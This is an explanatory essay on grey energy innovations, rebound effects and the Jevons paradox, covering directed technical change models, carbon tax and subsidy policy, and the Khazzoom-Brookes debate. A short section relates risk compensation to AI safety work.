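# Grey innovation and rebound effects in energy, and what they suggest for AI safety work

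## What clean, dirty and grey energy technologies are

Electronic fuel injection calculates how much petrol an engine needs from moment to moment and sprays in roughly that amount. It wastes less petrol than the carburettor, a simpler device in which passing air draws the fuel in, and had almost entirely replaced it in new American cars by the end of the 1980s. In US Environmental Protection Agency data on new cars going back to 1975, the fuel burnt per unit of engine power fell as manufacturers moved from carburettors to the direct injection used today (EPA, 2026).

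A more efficient petrol engine burns less fuel and emits less carbon dioxide per kilometre. Each kilometre also costs less, so some people will drive further, and some will buy a petrol car instead of taking the train or buying an electric car. Total emissions fall only if the savings per kilometre outweigh the emissions from this extra petrol driving, which can't be predicted from the engine's design alone.

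Economists who study how to steer energy research usually sort technologies by what they emit while supplying an energy service, which is what people want energy for (warmth, light or distance travelled, for example). A clean technology, such as a wind turbine or an electric car, supplies the service with little or no carbon dioxide. A dirty technology supplies it by burning fossil fuel. A grey innovation is an improvement that lowers a fossil technology's emissions per unit of service or, more broadly, one that could raise or lower emissions overall. "Clean" and "dirty" describe machines, while "grey" describes a change to a machine. Fuel injection, for example, is a grey innovation, but a petrol car that has it is still a dirty technology.

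"Grey" in this sense appears in research on directed technical change, the theory that prices, market size, existing knowledge and policy determine which technologies get researched. *Carbon Taxes, Path Dependency and Directed Technical Change* (Aghion, Dechezleprêtre and colleagues, 2012), a working paper on car patents, calls fuel-efficiency improvements grey because their environmental effect is ambiguous. They cut the fuel each car uses, but they also make fossil-fuel cars cheaper, so people consume more of them.

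Aghion, Dechezleprêtre and colleagues (2016) built the distinction into a small model in the published version of *Carbon Taxes, Path Dependency, and Directed Technical Change*. Buyers in the model pay for a bundle of a car and the energy to run it. For a petrol car, the bundle costs the price of the car plus the price of fuel divided by the car's fuel efficiency. Research that makes petrol cars cheaper to build is dirty innovation. It lowers the cost of the bundle, so more people buy it and fuel use rises. Research that improves fuel efficiency is grey innovation. Total fuel use equals the number of petrol bundles divided by their efficiency, and grey innovation raises both numbers, so fuel use can rise or fall. Research that makes electric cars cheaper to build or more energy-efficient is clean innovation, because either improvement draws buyers away from petrol.

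The economists give electronic fuel injection as an example of a grey invention. Their example of a purely dirty one is a twelve-cylinder engine, like those Aston Martin and Rolls-Royce put in their top models. Cars with such engines do about 15 miles to the gallon, less than half the average the economists give for new American cars in 2011. Most patents are harder to classify than these examples.

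### Efficient engines, carbon capture and batteries

Hybrid cars are hard to classify. A conventional hybrid has a petrol engine and a battery that recovers energy from braking, and EPA reports that such cars made up 15% of new American vehicles in model year 2024. They can't be plugged in, so all of their energy comes from petrol, which makes them a dirty technology with a very good grey improvement by the definitions above. Aghion and colleagues nonetheless count hybrids as clean, alongside electric and hydrogen cars. Their choice is defensible if hybrids are a step towards electric cars, but it classifies hybrids by the technology they lead to instead of by their emissions.

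Carbon capture equipment removes carbon dioxide from the exhaust of a power plant or factory so that it can be stored underground. The plant goes on burning coal or gas. The cut in emissions at the plant may be very large, larger than better engine design could achieve. But the operator may sell the carbon dioxide to an oil company, which injects it into an old field to push out more oil, and a government that expects capture to work later may feel less urgency to close fossil plants now.

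A grid battery stores electricity for later use and loses some in the process. It burns no fuel itself, so its effect on emissions is what the plants that charge it emit, minus what the plants it replaces would have emitted. The same battery can therefore lower or raise emissions. Emissions fall if it charges at noon from solar panels that would otherwise stand idle and replaces a gas plant in the evening, but they rise if it charges at night from a coal plant and replaces that same gas plant.

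Electric cars have a milder form of the same problem. The EPA notes that charging one can cause emissions at the power plant, and that the amount varies with the fuel, the place, the time of day and the weather. Aghion and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that in most plausible long-run scenarios the electricity will come from renewable sources. Calling electric cars "clean" therefore depends partly on a forecast about power grids, though probably a reasonable one.

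### The rebound effect

The rebound effect is the share of the expected energy saving from an efficiency gain that disappears because people respond by using more. Santetti (2025), in *The economy-wide rebound effect and U.S. business cycles*, gives the standard formula, which in plain terms is

rebound = 1 − (actual saving ÷ expected saving)

A car covers 10,000 kilometres a year and burns 8 litres per 100 kilometres, or 800 litres a year. A new engine cuts its fuel use per kilometre by 20%. If the owner's habits stay the same, she will burn 640 litres, so the expected saving is 160 litres. But she drives 5% more, or 10,500 kilometres, and burns 672 litres. The actual saving is 128 litres, which is 80% of the expected saving, so the rebound is 20%.

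The phrase "20% more efficient" is ambiguous, though. If it means 20% more kilometres per litre, fuel per kilometre falls by only a sixth, and the same 5% of extra driving produces a rebound of 25%. Estimates of rebound can differ just because researchers define efficiency differently.

At a rebound of zero, the whole expected saving is achieved, and at 100% none of it is. Above 100%, the efficiency gain raises total energy use. Economists call this backfire, or the Jevons paradox, after the British economist William Stanley Jevons, who argued in 1865 that efficiency would have this effect. The car owner would have to drive more than 25% further for backfire to occur. Sorrell (2007), in *The Rebound Effect*, an evidence review for the UK Energy Research Centre, adds that a negative rebound, with savings larger than expected, is possible in theory but unlikely in practice.

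The expected saving in the formula is an engineer's calculation, which can be wrong. Badly fitted loft insulation, for example, will save less than calculated even if nobody changes their behaviour. Sorrell therefore offers rebound as one explanation for disappointing savings, and a study that attributes the whole shortfall to rebound will overstate the rebound effect.

He distinguishes two ways that savings are lost. The direct rebound is extra use of the service that has become cheaper, like the additional 500 kilometres above. Part of it is substitution, as when someone drives to a place she used to reach by bus. The rest occurs because cheaper fuel leaves her slightly richer, and richer people consume more of most things, including driving. Factories have a direct rebound too. A factory that uses energy more efficiently earns more on each unit it makes, so it may expand its output.

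The indirect rebound covers all the other energy use that an efficiency improvement causes. Manufacturing and installing the better equipment takes energy. A driver may use the money she saves on petrol to buy a flight. If enough people use less fuel, its price drops, which encourages people without efficient cars to use more. Santetti gives an example from the supply side, where more efficient engines raise the demand for cars and therefore for steel, rubber, plastic and copper, all of which take energy to make.

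Sorrell defines the economy-wide rebound as the sum of the direct and indirect effects, usually within one country. CREDS, a British research centre on energy demand, instead groups direct and indirect rebounds as "micro-economic" and treats the macroeconomic rebound as a separate type. Sorrell's definition is more convenient for climate questions, because the effect on the climate depends only on the total rebound. The relevant total is the worldwide one over the long run, which he points out is also the hardest to estimate.

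Extra consumption can take the form of heavier, faster cars as well as extra kilometres. Aghion and colleagues cite work by the economist Christopher Knittel, which found that the fuel efficiency of American passenger cars rose by 6.5% between 1980 and 2004, while their horsepower rose by 80%. Carmakers had used most of the engineers' progress to make cars faster and larger. EPA figures, which also include vans, pickups and sport utility vehicles, show that the average fuel economy of new vehicles declined slowly from 1987 to 2004, even though engines kept improving. A study that compares only fuel per kilometre with kilometres driven will miss this extra consumption, because engine improvements used for weight and speed don't reduce fuel per kilometre.

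### Elasticity of demand

The size of a rebound depends mainly on how strongly people respond to price. Economists measure that response by the elasticity of demand, which is the percentage change in the quantity people buy divided by the percentage change in price, when nothing else changes. If cinema tickets go up by 10% and sales drop by 5%, the elasticity is −0.5. The minus sign shows that price and quantity move in opposite directions, and people often drop it in conversation. Demand is inelastic when the number, ignoring its sign, is below 1, and elastic when it is above 1. Demand for salt is extremely inelastic, but demand for one particular brand of salt is very elastic because buyers can easily switch to another.

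In the car example, the fuel cost of a kilometre fell by 20% and the distance rose by 5%, which gives an elasticity of 0.25. The rebound was slightly lower, at 20%, because the owner drives the extra kilometres in a car that burns less fuel. For small improvements, the direct rebound almost equals the elasticity of driving with respect to its fuel cost. The direct effect can therefore cause backfire by itself only where demand is elastic.

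However, the owner also pays for the car, insurance and repairs, so a 20% cut in her fuel bill reduces the total cost of driving by much less than 20%. Sorrell argues more generally that when energy is a small share of a service's cost, demand for the service should respond less to the price of energy than to the total cost of the service.

The link between rebound and elasticity is useful because the effects of fuel prices are easier to study than those of engine efficiency. Sorrell described the usual method in the Breakthrough Institute interview *Understanding Energy Efficiency Rebound*. Researchers use data on fuel prices, vehicle efficiency and distance travelled to estimate how driving responds to the cost per mile. That cost has varied mostly because of fuel prices, which have changed far more than efficiency. So researchers assume that drivers respond to a more efficient car exactly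 as they would to cheaper petrol.

Drivers may not respond to a gain in efficiency as they would to an equivalent fall in the price of fuel, because the price on a petrol station sign is easier to notice than an efficiency figure in a brochure. The studies of car purchases that Aghion and colleagues review disagree on a related question. One study of around 86 million transactions found that buyers react less to fuel costs than to an equal change in the price of the car, while another team with similar data found a much larger reaction to fuel prices. If the first study is right, a more efficient engine attracts fewer new buyers to petrol cars than the simple model implies, and grey innovation looks somewhat better.

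### Protective and dangerous technology

Grey technology also interests people whose main concern is not energy. In 2002 the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed "differential technological development". Bans on a lucrative technology rarely hold, he argued, so society should try to slow dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of other technologies. Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, emphasizes the order in which technologies arrive. For example, a vaccine is worth far more if it exists before the pathogen escapes.

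Sandberg gives clean power as an example of a substitute technology, which delivers the same benefit as a risky technology with less risk. His example of a safety technology, which modifies the risky technology so that it does less harm, is carbon capture. He recommends speeding up both kinds. But a safety technology leaves the dangerous technology in use and may make it more attractive, which is the defining problem with grey innovation. This rebound is an indirect effect, and Sandberg acknowledges that his strategy works best when a protective technology acts directly on the problem and less well when its effects pass through several steps.

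Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, doubts that anyone can reliably say which technologies are protective. One of his examples is the shield against long-range missiles that Ronald Reagan proposed for the United States. Many analysts feared that this seemingly defensive technology would encourage a first strike, because a country with a shield would be safe from retaliation. Nielsen grants that some cases are clear enough, such as fire-resistant building materials, and sees trouble mostly in long-run judgements about new technologies.

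Sandberg thinks the strategy clearly applies to artificial intelligence, because methods for making powerful systems safe ought to exist before the systems do. The worry that carries over from energy is risk compensation, in which people take more risk because an activity has become safer. If developers respond to safer AI by deploying it more widely or giving it more freedom to act, then some safety work is closer to a grey technology such as fuel injection than to a clean one such as wind turbines.

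Energy economists have argued over their version of the problem for much longer, and they can measure energy use in litres and kilowatt-hours. Aghion and colleagues concentrate on clean technology, partly because of the rebound effect and partly because there are technical limits to a combustion engine's efficiency. Sorrell names Len Brookes and Horace Herring as writers who, like Jevons, think rebounds are large enough to cancel the savings from efficiency altogether. Amory Lovins, Lee Schipper and Michael Grubb think most rebounds are minor, because demand for most energy services is inelastic and energy is a small part of their cost. On that view, partial improvements are well worth having. Sorrell concludes that efficiency is still an effective way to cut energy use and emissions, though the savings are smaller than usually calculated. He also thinks the two camps are partly arguing about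 different things, because some writers use "the rebound effect" to mean only the direct effect, while Jevons and his successors worried mainly about the indirect ones.

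## The case for sorting energy technologies into clean and dirty

Economists who sort energy technologies into clean and dirty know that some fit neither well. They keep the two classes because they mainly want to know what researchers will work on next, and they think that depends on which technology is already ahead.

According to the review chapter *Directed Technical Change and Environmental Economics* (2022), economists at first took technical progress as given in their climate models, and the best policy in those models was a steadily rising tax on greenhouse gases. But research responds to prices. *The Environment and Directed Technical Change* (Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues, 2012) cites a study of air conditioners, which found that innovation made them cheaper to buy while energy prices were stable and more efficient after oil prices rose. (Efficient air conditioners are arguably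 grey, so some of this evidence comes from technologies that don't fit well into either the clean or the dirty class.) If prices can steer research, governments can steer it too.

### Two inputs and a choice for scientists

The 2012 model describes an economy that makes a single final good from a clean input and a dirty one, roughly non-fossil and fossil energy:

Y = (Yc^((ε−1)/ε) + Yd^((ε−1)/ε))^(ε/(ε−1))

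Y is final output, and Yc and Yd are the amounts of clean and dirty input. The elasticity of substitution, ε, measures how easily buyers swap one input for the other. If the price of the dirty input rises by 1% relative to the price of the clean one, the ratio of clean to dirty input rises by about ε%. The inputs are substitutes if ε is above 1 and complements, like cars and tyres, if it is below 1. In the formula, ε is the same for any mix of inputs.

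Workers make each input with machines. In every period, each scientist chooses whether to work on clean or dirty machines. If she succeeds, she improves one machine by a fixed percentage and profits from a patent that lasts one period. Later scientists in the same sector start from her improved machine. Each unit of dirty input does a fixed amount of environmental damage, and the environment slowly regenerates. If environmental quality falls to zero, it never recovers. Acemoglu and colleagues call this an environmental disaster and set it at 6°C of warming in their numerical example.

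Scientists go where they expect more profit. If they are equally likely to succeed in either sector, the expected profit from clean research divided by that from dirty research is

(clean price ÷ dirty price)^(1/(1−α)) × (clean workers ÷ dirty workers) × (clean productivity ÷ dirty productivity)

where α is the share of income spent on machines, one third in the example. The first term is the price effect, which favours the more backward sector because its input is dearer. The second is the market-size effect: a sector with more workers buys more machines. The third is the productivity effect, which favours the advanced sector because a 10% improvement to a good machine is worth more than a 10% improvement to a poor one.

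In this model the price and productivity effects cancel out, because an input's relative price falls as its machines get better. That leaves market size, which itself depends on productivity. Ignoring progress within the current period, the profit ratio becomes

(clean productivity ÷ dirty productivity)^((1−α)(ε−1))

Suppose clean technology is half as productive as dirty technology. If ε is 3, the exponent is 4/3, and clean research earns about 40% as much as dirty research. If ε is 10, it earns less than 2% as much. But if ε is 0.5, the exponent is negative, and clean research earns about 26% more than dirty research. When the inputs are good substitutes, buyers switch to the more productive one, and research shifts toward it too.

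Path dependence is the tendency to keep innovating where knowledge already exists. In the theory behind it, fossil technology starts ahead, so it attracts all the research, which widens its lead. Without intervention, dirty production grows until disaster. Aghion and colleagues found a similar tendency in car patents.

The argument assumes that progress in fossil technology doesn't help clean technology. Acemoglu and colleagues think this is realistic, and add that some spillover between the sectors would not change their conclusions as long as clean research could eventually advance on clean knowledge alone. Scientists could also switch to clean research without any help if fuel became scarce and extraction costs rose enough to shrink the market for dirty machines. The economists doubt that this will happen soon with coal.

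### Why a temporary subsidy can be enough

If clean technology were ahead, path dependence would favour it too. A government can put it ahead by topping up the profits from clean research until scientists prefer it. In the example above, with ε at 3 and clean technology half as productive, the top-up would have to be roughly 150% of profits. Clean machines would then improve by about 2% a year, the rate that Acemoglu and colleagues assume, while dirty machines would not improve. Clean technology would catch up in about 35 years. The government could end the subsidy soon afterwards, because clean research would then be more profitable than dirty research without it.

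Redirecting research doesn't guarantee that emissions fall. Better clean machines draw workers out of the dirty sector, but they also make the whole economy richer and the dirty input relatively more expensive, which encourages firms to produce more of it. The first effect is stronger if ε is at least 1/(1−α), which is 1.5 when α is one third. If ε is 3, dirty production eventually halves each time clean productivity doubles. If ε is 1.2, dirty production keeps growing slowly even though nobody is improving dirty machines any more, so the government has to intervene permanently.

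If the clean and dirty inputs are complements, the outlook is much worse. Research goes first to the less advanced clean sector and then to both sectors, and a temporary subsidy does not change this in the long run. Growth requires more of both inputs, so the only way to prevent disaster is to stop economic growth. Acemoglu and colleagues call this the "Greenpeace answer".

"The Environment and Directed Technical Change" argues that clean and dirty energy are close substitutes, since renewable energy can do the same jobs as fossil energy once people can store and transport it efficiently. It doesn't estimate the elasticity of substitution between them, ε, but tries values of 3 and 10. At 10, the best policy moves all research to clean technology immediately, and clean inputs make up 90% of the total within 30 years. At 3, reaching 90% takes more than a century, even if the government gives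 future generations almost the same weight as the present one. If ε is 3 and the government discounts the future at 1.5% a year, the rate used by the climate economist William Nordhaus, research switches only after about 50 years and temperatures rise for about 300, to a peak fairly close to the disaster level.

A constant ε may also be wrong for energy. *Switching Economics for Physics and the Carbon Price Inflation* (2016) argues that one energy technology can replace another completely, and that replacement tends to get easier as the new one spreads. If that is right, early support for clean technology might achieve more than a constant ε implies, because it would also make later substitution easier. Elasticities also matter for production subsidies. In the model of *General Equilibrium Effects of Carbon Offsets* (2026), paying clean energy producers more raises their output only if the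 economy can adjust its inputs.

A research subsidy does little about emissions from the dirty machines already in use, so the best policy in the 2012 model also includes a carbon tax. The tax cuts emissions now, and the subsidy changes which technologies will exist later. A carbon tax alone could do both, since it also makes dirty research less profitable, but it would have to be much higher. In one numerical case, it starts 40 times higher than it would alongside a subsidy. Across the four cases, relying on the tax alone reduces welfare by as much as losing 1% to 3% of consumption would.

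Waiting is costly because the technology gap keeps growing, but the strength of the model's case for urgent action depends heavily on its assumptions. A ten-year delay costs 8.5% of consumption with an ε of 10 and a very low discount rate, compared with only 0.04% with an ε of 3 and the higher discount rate.

International agreement may matter less than expected. The working-paper version of *The Environment and Directed Technical Change* (Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues, 2009) includes a two-country extension in which regulation in the rich North alone may be enough to prevent a global disaster, again if the inputs are good enough substitutes.

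### Estimates from American energy firms

Acemoglu, Akcigit and colleagues built a more detailed model in *Transition to Clean Technology* (2016) and estimated it from data on 1,576 innovative American energy firms between 1975 and 2004. In the model, clean and dirty technologies compete to make each of many products, and whichever is cheaper after tax wins the whole market for that product. Each ordinary innovation makes a technology about 6% more productive. About 4% of innovations are breakthroughs, which move a lagging technology just ahead of its rival.

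Clean research is path dependent. If clean technology is 20 steps behind in some product, an inventor who moves it one step forward still has nothing to sell. But if clean research continues anyway, more and more products come within one step of being profitable. The economists used patents to estimate the starting gaps, and found that clean technology led in 9% of product lines while dirty technology was at least 20 steps ahead in 11%.

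With no policy, clean research dies out and temperatures rise by a further 11°C over 200 years. The best policy starts with a very large research subsidy and a low carbon tax. As clean technology improves, the subsidy falls and the tax rises to almost 90% after 130 years, before returning to zero by about year 180. This policy keeps warming below 2°C. Without the subsidy, the tax has to exceed 300%, and the loss is equivalent to 1.9% of consumption.

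A 50-year delay costs only 1.7%, which is surprisingly little for a paper that recommends acting quickly. The cost is low partly because the economists used a modest estimate of climate damage from earlier work. When they made the damage five times larger, the cost rose to about 12.5%.

They also simulated American policy of the time. The federal government paid for 49% of research at clean firms and 11% at dirty ones, which amounts to a 43% subsidy for clean research relative to dirty. Without a carbon tax, this isn't enough to redirect research, and almost all welfare is eventually lost. Adding a 23% carbon tax redirects research and reduces the loss to 1.2%. This difference shows how much can depend on getting clean research to the point where it sustains itself. I'm wary of the exact figures because they come from applying data on American firms to the whole world for centuries.

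### What the models assume about grey technology

In the 2012 model, each unit of dirty input causes the same emissions, however good the machines are. Better dirty machines make the input cheaper, so the economy uses more of it. With an ε of 3, a 1% improvement in dirty technology raises dirty production, and therefore emissions, by between 1% and 2%. Treating a more efficient petrol engine as a better dirty machine in this model therefore means assuming backfire.

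The economists made the same choice deliberately in 2016. They could have tied emissions to the amount of fuel burnt, but progress in dirty technology would then have reduced emissions per unit of energy, and they wanted to avoid this "blurring of the distinction between clean and dirty technologies". They also tested the alternative, adding cheaper fuel extraction so that emissions would still be high enough to matter. The best policy still relied heavily on research subsidies, but the carbon tax went much higher and came down only after about 500 years. Their case for subsidising clean research therefore doesn't seem to depend on this choice, although the test doesn't show that dirty innovation is always harmful.

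Two classes can also describe some mixed products. Acemoglu and colleagues show that their 2012 model is equivalent to one in which clean and dirty machines each perform some of the tasks needed to make a single good. Clean innovation then lowers pollution from the whole process because clean machines take over more of the tasks. A plug-in hybrid that makes short trips on electricity and long ones on petrol fits this description quite well.

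The 2012 paper also has a variant with real grey innovation, in which there is only one type of machine and scientists can make it either more productive or less polluting. Subsidies for pollution-reducing research can still prevent disaster, but they slow long-run growth by drawing scientists away from other work. They also have to be permanent, because a cleaner version of a dirty machine never replaces the dirty machine, so the research never reaches the point where the market would sustain it without subsidies.

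I think this is a better argument for the two-class view than backfire, because it applies even if the rebound effect is small. However, it fits carbon capture better than engine efficiency. Capture equipment only adds to a power plant's costs unless someone buys the carbon dioxide or taxes its release. An efficient engine saves its owner money on petrol, so carmakers have a reason to develop it without a subsidy.

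Economists who use the two classes don't treat all efficiency research as dirty. The 2016 paper counts patents for energy conservation as clean and leaves carbon capture to future work. *Green Innovation* (Hémous, 2024), a lecture by one of the economists behind the 2012 model, lists research on clean and dirty innovation separately from research on innovations that save or use energy.

### Pricing emissions and labelling technologies

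A tax on each tonne of carbon dioxide requires no decision about which technologies are clean. The driver in the earlier example, whose new engine cut her petrol use from 800 litres a year to 672, would pay 16% less carbon tax. If she drove so much more that she burnt 850 litres, she would pay more than before. The tax therefore rewards the efficiency gain and charges for the rebound, whether or not her engine counts as grey. It would also make a grid battery more expensive to charge from a coal plant than from spare solar power.

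The variant with pollution-reducing research supports this defence. If patents lasted forever and rivals could not build on each other's inventions, a carbon tax would produce the right amount of such research without a research subsidy. (A subsidy for using machines would still be needed to correct for monopoly prices.) In reality, patents expire and rivals build on each other's work, so inventors capture only part of the benefit they create, which is a reason to subsidise research as well as tax emissions.

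But a research subsidy does need labels, because a government has to choose what to fund before anyone knows how people will use the result. Acemoglu and colleagues allow for bad choices in their 2016 model by assuming that 10% of subsidy spending is wasted. They mention Solyndra, an American solar panel maker that went bankrupt after receiving about $500 million in federal support. Their main conclusions also hold when they assume no waste or 20% waste.

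Mislabelling a technology can do more harm than wasting money. A failed solar company costs money but doesn't improve fossil technology, whereas a subsidy for a better petrol engine might succeed completely and still delay the switch to electric cars. The models don't include this second kind of mistake, which matters most for grey technology.

Supporters of the two-class view can reply that this is why governments should fund only technologies that replace fossil fuels and leave the grey ones to the carbon tax. Any grey technology that really lowers emissions would then be rewarded through lower tax bills. I find this division of labour convincing where a carbon tax exists and is high enough. However, it has to be a tax on emissions, and the "carbon tax" in both main models is a tax on dirty production. A coal plant that captured most of its carbon dioxide would pay little tax on its emissions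 but the full tax on its production. Where there is no carbon tax, as the 2016 paper assumed for the United States at the time, grey innovators get no reward for the emissions they prevent, and nobody pays for the emissions that rebound adds.

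## The case that efficiency gains increase fuel use

The 2012 model of Acemoglu and colleagues assumes that better fossil machines increase fossil fuel use. Almost 150 years earlier, Jevons had argued that this actually happened with British coal.

### Jevons on engines and iron

Jevons (1865), in *The Coal Question*, asked how long Britain could keep growing on cheap coal. He expected rising costs, rather than empty mines, to set the limit. As miners dug deeper, coal would become so expensive that industry would move to places with cheaper supplies, such as Pennsylvania. Jevons thought Britain burnt so much coal because its engines were economical, so he called the common hope that better engines and furnaces would make the coal last longer "wholly a confusion of ideas".

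Engineers of the time measured an engine's "duty", the pounds of water it could raise by one foot on a bushel (84 pounds) of coal. Jevons put the average at 5.6 million in 1769. James Watt's engine reached 21.6 million in the 1770s, and the best engines reached 80 million by 1850. Jevons also had figures on total fuel use for the Scottish iron industry. Ironworks cut the coal needed per ton of iron to less than a third of its former amount, and their total coal consumption then rose tenfold.

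Jevons started from the fact that the coal an industry burns is the number of furnaces multiplied by the coal each one uses. If furnaces need less coal per ton of iron, ironmasters make more profit, which attracts capital. New furnaces open, the price of iron falls and people buy more of it. Eventually the extra furnaces burn more coal than the better design saves. Where this didn't happen within one industry, Jevons expected that industry's progress to raise coal use in others.

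Efficiency also made new uses affordable. Thomas Savery's early steam pump wasted so much heat that it was too expensive to run. In Jevons's words, "it consumed no coal, because its rate of consumption was too high". Thomas Newcomen, John Smeaton and Watt each reduced the waste, which made steam pumping worthwhile in more places. Jevons expected the same of steam ploughs, which could barely compete with horses in 1865, and of steamships, where a better engine would save hold space as well as coal.

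He made an exception for household fires, which burnt about a third of the coal. He thought that if families kept smaller fires, most of the coal they saved would remain for later generations. But these families would save coal by going without warmth, which doesn't make heat any cheaper and so gives nobody a reason to use more.

### The condition for backfire

A short formula shows when the blast-furnace argument works. Let n be the elasticity of demand for a service with respect to its full cost, ignoring the minus sign, and let s be fuel's share of that cost. Suppose efficiency improves by 1%. The fuel cost of each unit of service falls by about 1%, so the full cost falls by s × 1%. People respond by buying n × s × 1% more of the service. Each unit now needs about 1% less fuel, so

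percentage change in fuel use ≈ n × s − 1

Backfire requires n × s to be above 1, so demand has to be more elastic when fuel's share is smaller. For small improvements, n × s is also the direct rebound. The formula assumes that the improvement is free and that fuel prices and other costs stay the same, and it leaves out indirect effects.

If coal is 60% of an ironworks' cost of making iron and the elasticity of demand for iron is 2, the elasticity times the cost share (n × s) is 1.2, and each 1% gain in efficiency raises coal use by 0.2%. If petrol is 25% of a driver's full cost of driving and her elasticity of demand for driving is 1, n × s is 0.25, and the same gain cuts her petrol use by 0.75%. Her elasticity would have to be above 4 for the gain to increase her petrol use.

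Backfire also tends to fade as efficiency improves, because fuel becomes a smaller share of the cost. If the ironworks doubles its efficiency and its other costs don't change, its coal use rises by about 2%. A second doubling reduces coal use to 17% below the original level. For fuel use to keep rising over a long series of improvements, other costs usually have to fall too, or new uses have to appear.

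### Khazzoom and Brookes

In 1978, the US Congress required the Department of Energy to set efficiency standards for household appliances. Khazzoom (1980), in *Economic Implications of Mandated Efficiency in Standards for Household Appliances*, objected that forecasters mechanically assumed a 1% gain in appliance efficiency would cut energy demand by 1%. Ruderman (1988), in *Do Appliance Efficiency Standards Really Save Energy?*, traces this objection to the idea that greater efficiency is equivalent to cheaper energy, which researchers also use to study driving. Lower running costs may also lead people to buy more appliances. Khazzoom concluded that indiscriminate standards would backfire, but that selective standards could work if energy prices were high enough to restrain demand.

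Besen and Johnson (1981) replied in *Economic implications of mandated efficiency standards for household appliances* that a standard, unlike a free improvement, must raise the combined cost of buying and running an appliance, so people will want less of the service and energy use will necessarily fall. This is a good reply if buyers already choose the cheapest combination of purchase price and running costs. If they overlook running costs, a standard can make the service cheaper overall, and Khazzoom's mechanism applies again. The case for backfire is therefore strongest for inventions that lower total costs, which are also the ones firms adopt without being told to.

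Len Brookes made a broader claim about whole economies in *Energy Efficiency and The Greenhouse Effect* (1990), which answered a paper that found efficiency several times more cost-effective than nuclear power for limiting greenhouse gases. He wrote that people had known for at least 125 years (that is, since Jevons) that more efficient energy use goes together with higher total and per-person consumption.

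Sorrell and Dimitropoulos (2007), in *UKERC Review of Evidence for the Rebound Effect*, identify three main arguments in Brookes's work. One is that better forms of energy, especially electricity, made workers and machines so much more productive that energy use rose even though each unit of output needed less of it. Most of the evidence for this comes from the energy historian Sam Schurr. Sorrell and Dimitropoulos object that Schurr studied the switch to better fuels, which isn't the same as getting more out of a given fuel.

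Brookes also criticized the usual way of calculating past savings, in which analysts work out how much energy today's economy would need at past levels of efficiency. If efficiency gains helped the economy grow, the economy would have been smaller without them, so the calculation exaggerates the savings. This warning is sound, but it doesn't establish that the true savings were negative. Finally, Brookes argued that efficiency helps an economy absorb a rise in energy prices, so that it uses more energy than it otherwise would. That argument depends on demand for useful energy always growing faster than income, an assumption based on a study that nobody has updated.

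### Saunders's growth model

Saunders (1992), in *The Khazzoom-Brookes postulate and neoclassical growth*, put the claim into the standard mathematics of economic growth. His "postulate" is that, if real energy prices don't change, efficiency gains will raise energy consumption above what it would have been without them. He tested it in models where an economy produces output from capital, labour and energy. The best-known version uses a Cobb-Douglas production function:

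Y = K^a × L^b × (vE)^c, with a + b + c = 1

Y is output, K is capital, L is labour, E is energy and v is the efficiency with which the economy uses energy. Firms buy energy until the last unit adds as much to output as it costs. With this function, they always spend the same fraction, c, of the value of output on energy. If the price of energy is p, measured in units of output, then E = cY/p. A rise in v increases output, so energy use increases in the same proportion as output. Efficiency gains never lower energy use per unit of output in this economy, so they always backfire.

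The backfire can be very small, though. If energy is 5% of the value of output, and capital and labour stay fixed, a 1% gain in efficiency raises energy use by about 0.05%, a rebound of 105%. The complete loss of the expected 1% saving matters more than this small increase, and it follows directly from assuming a constant spending share.

A more general function lets the elasticity of substitution vary. Here the elasticity measures how easily firms can replace workers and machines with energy, or the reverse, whereas the previous section's elasticity was between clean and dirty energy. When substitution is easy, firms respond to cheaper energy services by using many more of them. They have much less reason to do so if every machine needs a fixed amount of useful energy.

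According to Sorrell and Dimitropoulos, Saunders later worked out that backfire occurs in this model, with capital and labour fixed, if the elasticity is above 1 minus energy's share of the value of output. With a share of 5%, the threshold is 0.95. There is no rebound at an elasticity of zero. At 0.5, the rebound is about 53%, so a 1% gain in efficiency cuts energy use by almost half a percent.

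*The Energy Rebound Battle*, in Issues in Science and Technology, recounts that Saunders tried several production functions and found that whether backfire occurred depended on how easily energy could replace other inputs. The result also depends on the order in which the model combines the inputs. The threshold above applies if the model first combines capital with labour and then adds energy. If it first combines energy with capital, or energy with labour, backfire always occurs. Several functions that economists commonly use can produce only one answer, whatever data they are fitted to. Saunders therefore showed that backfire is consistent with mainstream growth theory, and he was careful not to call this a proof.

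The economist Richard Howarth objected in 1997 that people consume services such as heat and light, not raw energy. These services also require equipment and labour, so fuel is only part of their cost, and they are only part of the cost of final goods. He concluded that the rebound should be small, which amounts to arguing that s in the simple condition is well below 1. Saunders (2000), in *Does Predicted Rebound Depend on Distinguishing Between Energy and Energy Services?*, answered that adding a separate energy-services sector doesn't change his own results. Both conclusions follow from their assumptions. Howarth assumed that equipment and fuel combine in fixed proportions, while Saunders let them replace each other as in a Cobb-Douglas function.

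Saunders concluded that efficiency research saves a lot of energy where substitution is difficult but is more likely to backfire where it is easy. A carbon tax is an expensive way to cut fuel use in the first case and a cheap one in the second. Casey (2017) is less hopeful about efficiency policy even where substitution is difficult. He used a "putty-clay" model, in which firms can choose how much energy a machine will need before they build it but not afterwards. In this model, meeting international climate goals would require energy prices including tax to be 273% higher in 2055 than without any policy, compared with 136% in a Cobb-Douglas model. He also found that no policy could reduce energy use in the long run without raising prices, which leaves only a limited role for efficiency standards and research subsidies.

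### Why steam engines and new markets are the likeliest cases

Sorrell and Dimitropoulos think backfire is most likely with general-purpose technologies, such as steam engines, electric motors and computers, which many industries can use and which have a lot of room for improvement. A fall in their cost can make several new uses profitable at once, as Jevons expected with ploughs and ships, and n can then be very high for a while.

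These technologies also tend to reduce costs other than energy. Suppose fuel is 20% of the cost of a service and the elasticity of demand is 1.5. A 1% gain in fuel efficiency alone cuts fuel use by 0.7%. But if the same redesign also cuts all other costs by 1%, people buy 1.5% more of the service and fuel use rises by 0.5%. This weakens the common argument that rebounds must be small because energy is a small part of costs. It doesn't strengthen the case for backfire from technologies like loft insulation, which save little besides heat.

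Jevons compared coal with labour. He wrote that sewing machines reduced the work in each garment, yet seamstresses often earned more because demand grew so much. The Breakthrough Institute's *Energy Emergence* makes the same comparison, pointing out that no economist expects a gain in labour productivity to cause an equal fall in employment. The analogy is limited because labour has historically been a much larger share of production costs than energy. A 10% gain in labour productivity therefore lowers prices much more than a 10% gain in energy efficiency, except for products such as iron or aluminium that take a lot of energy to make.

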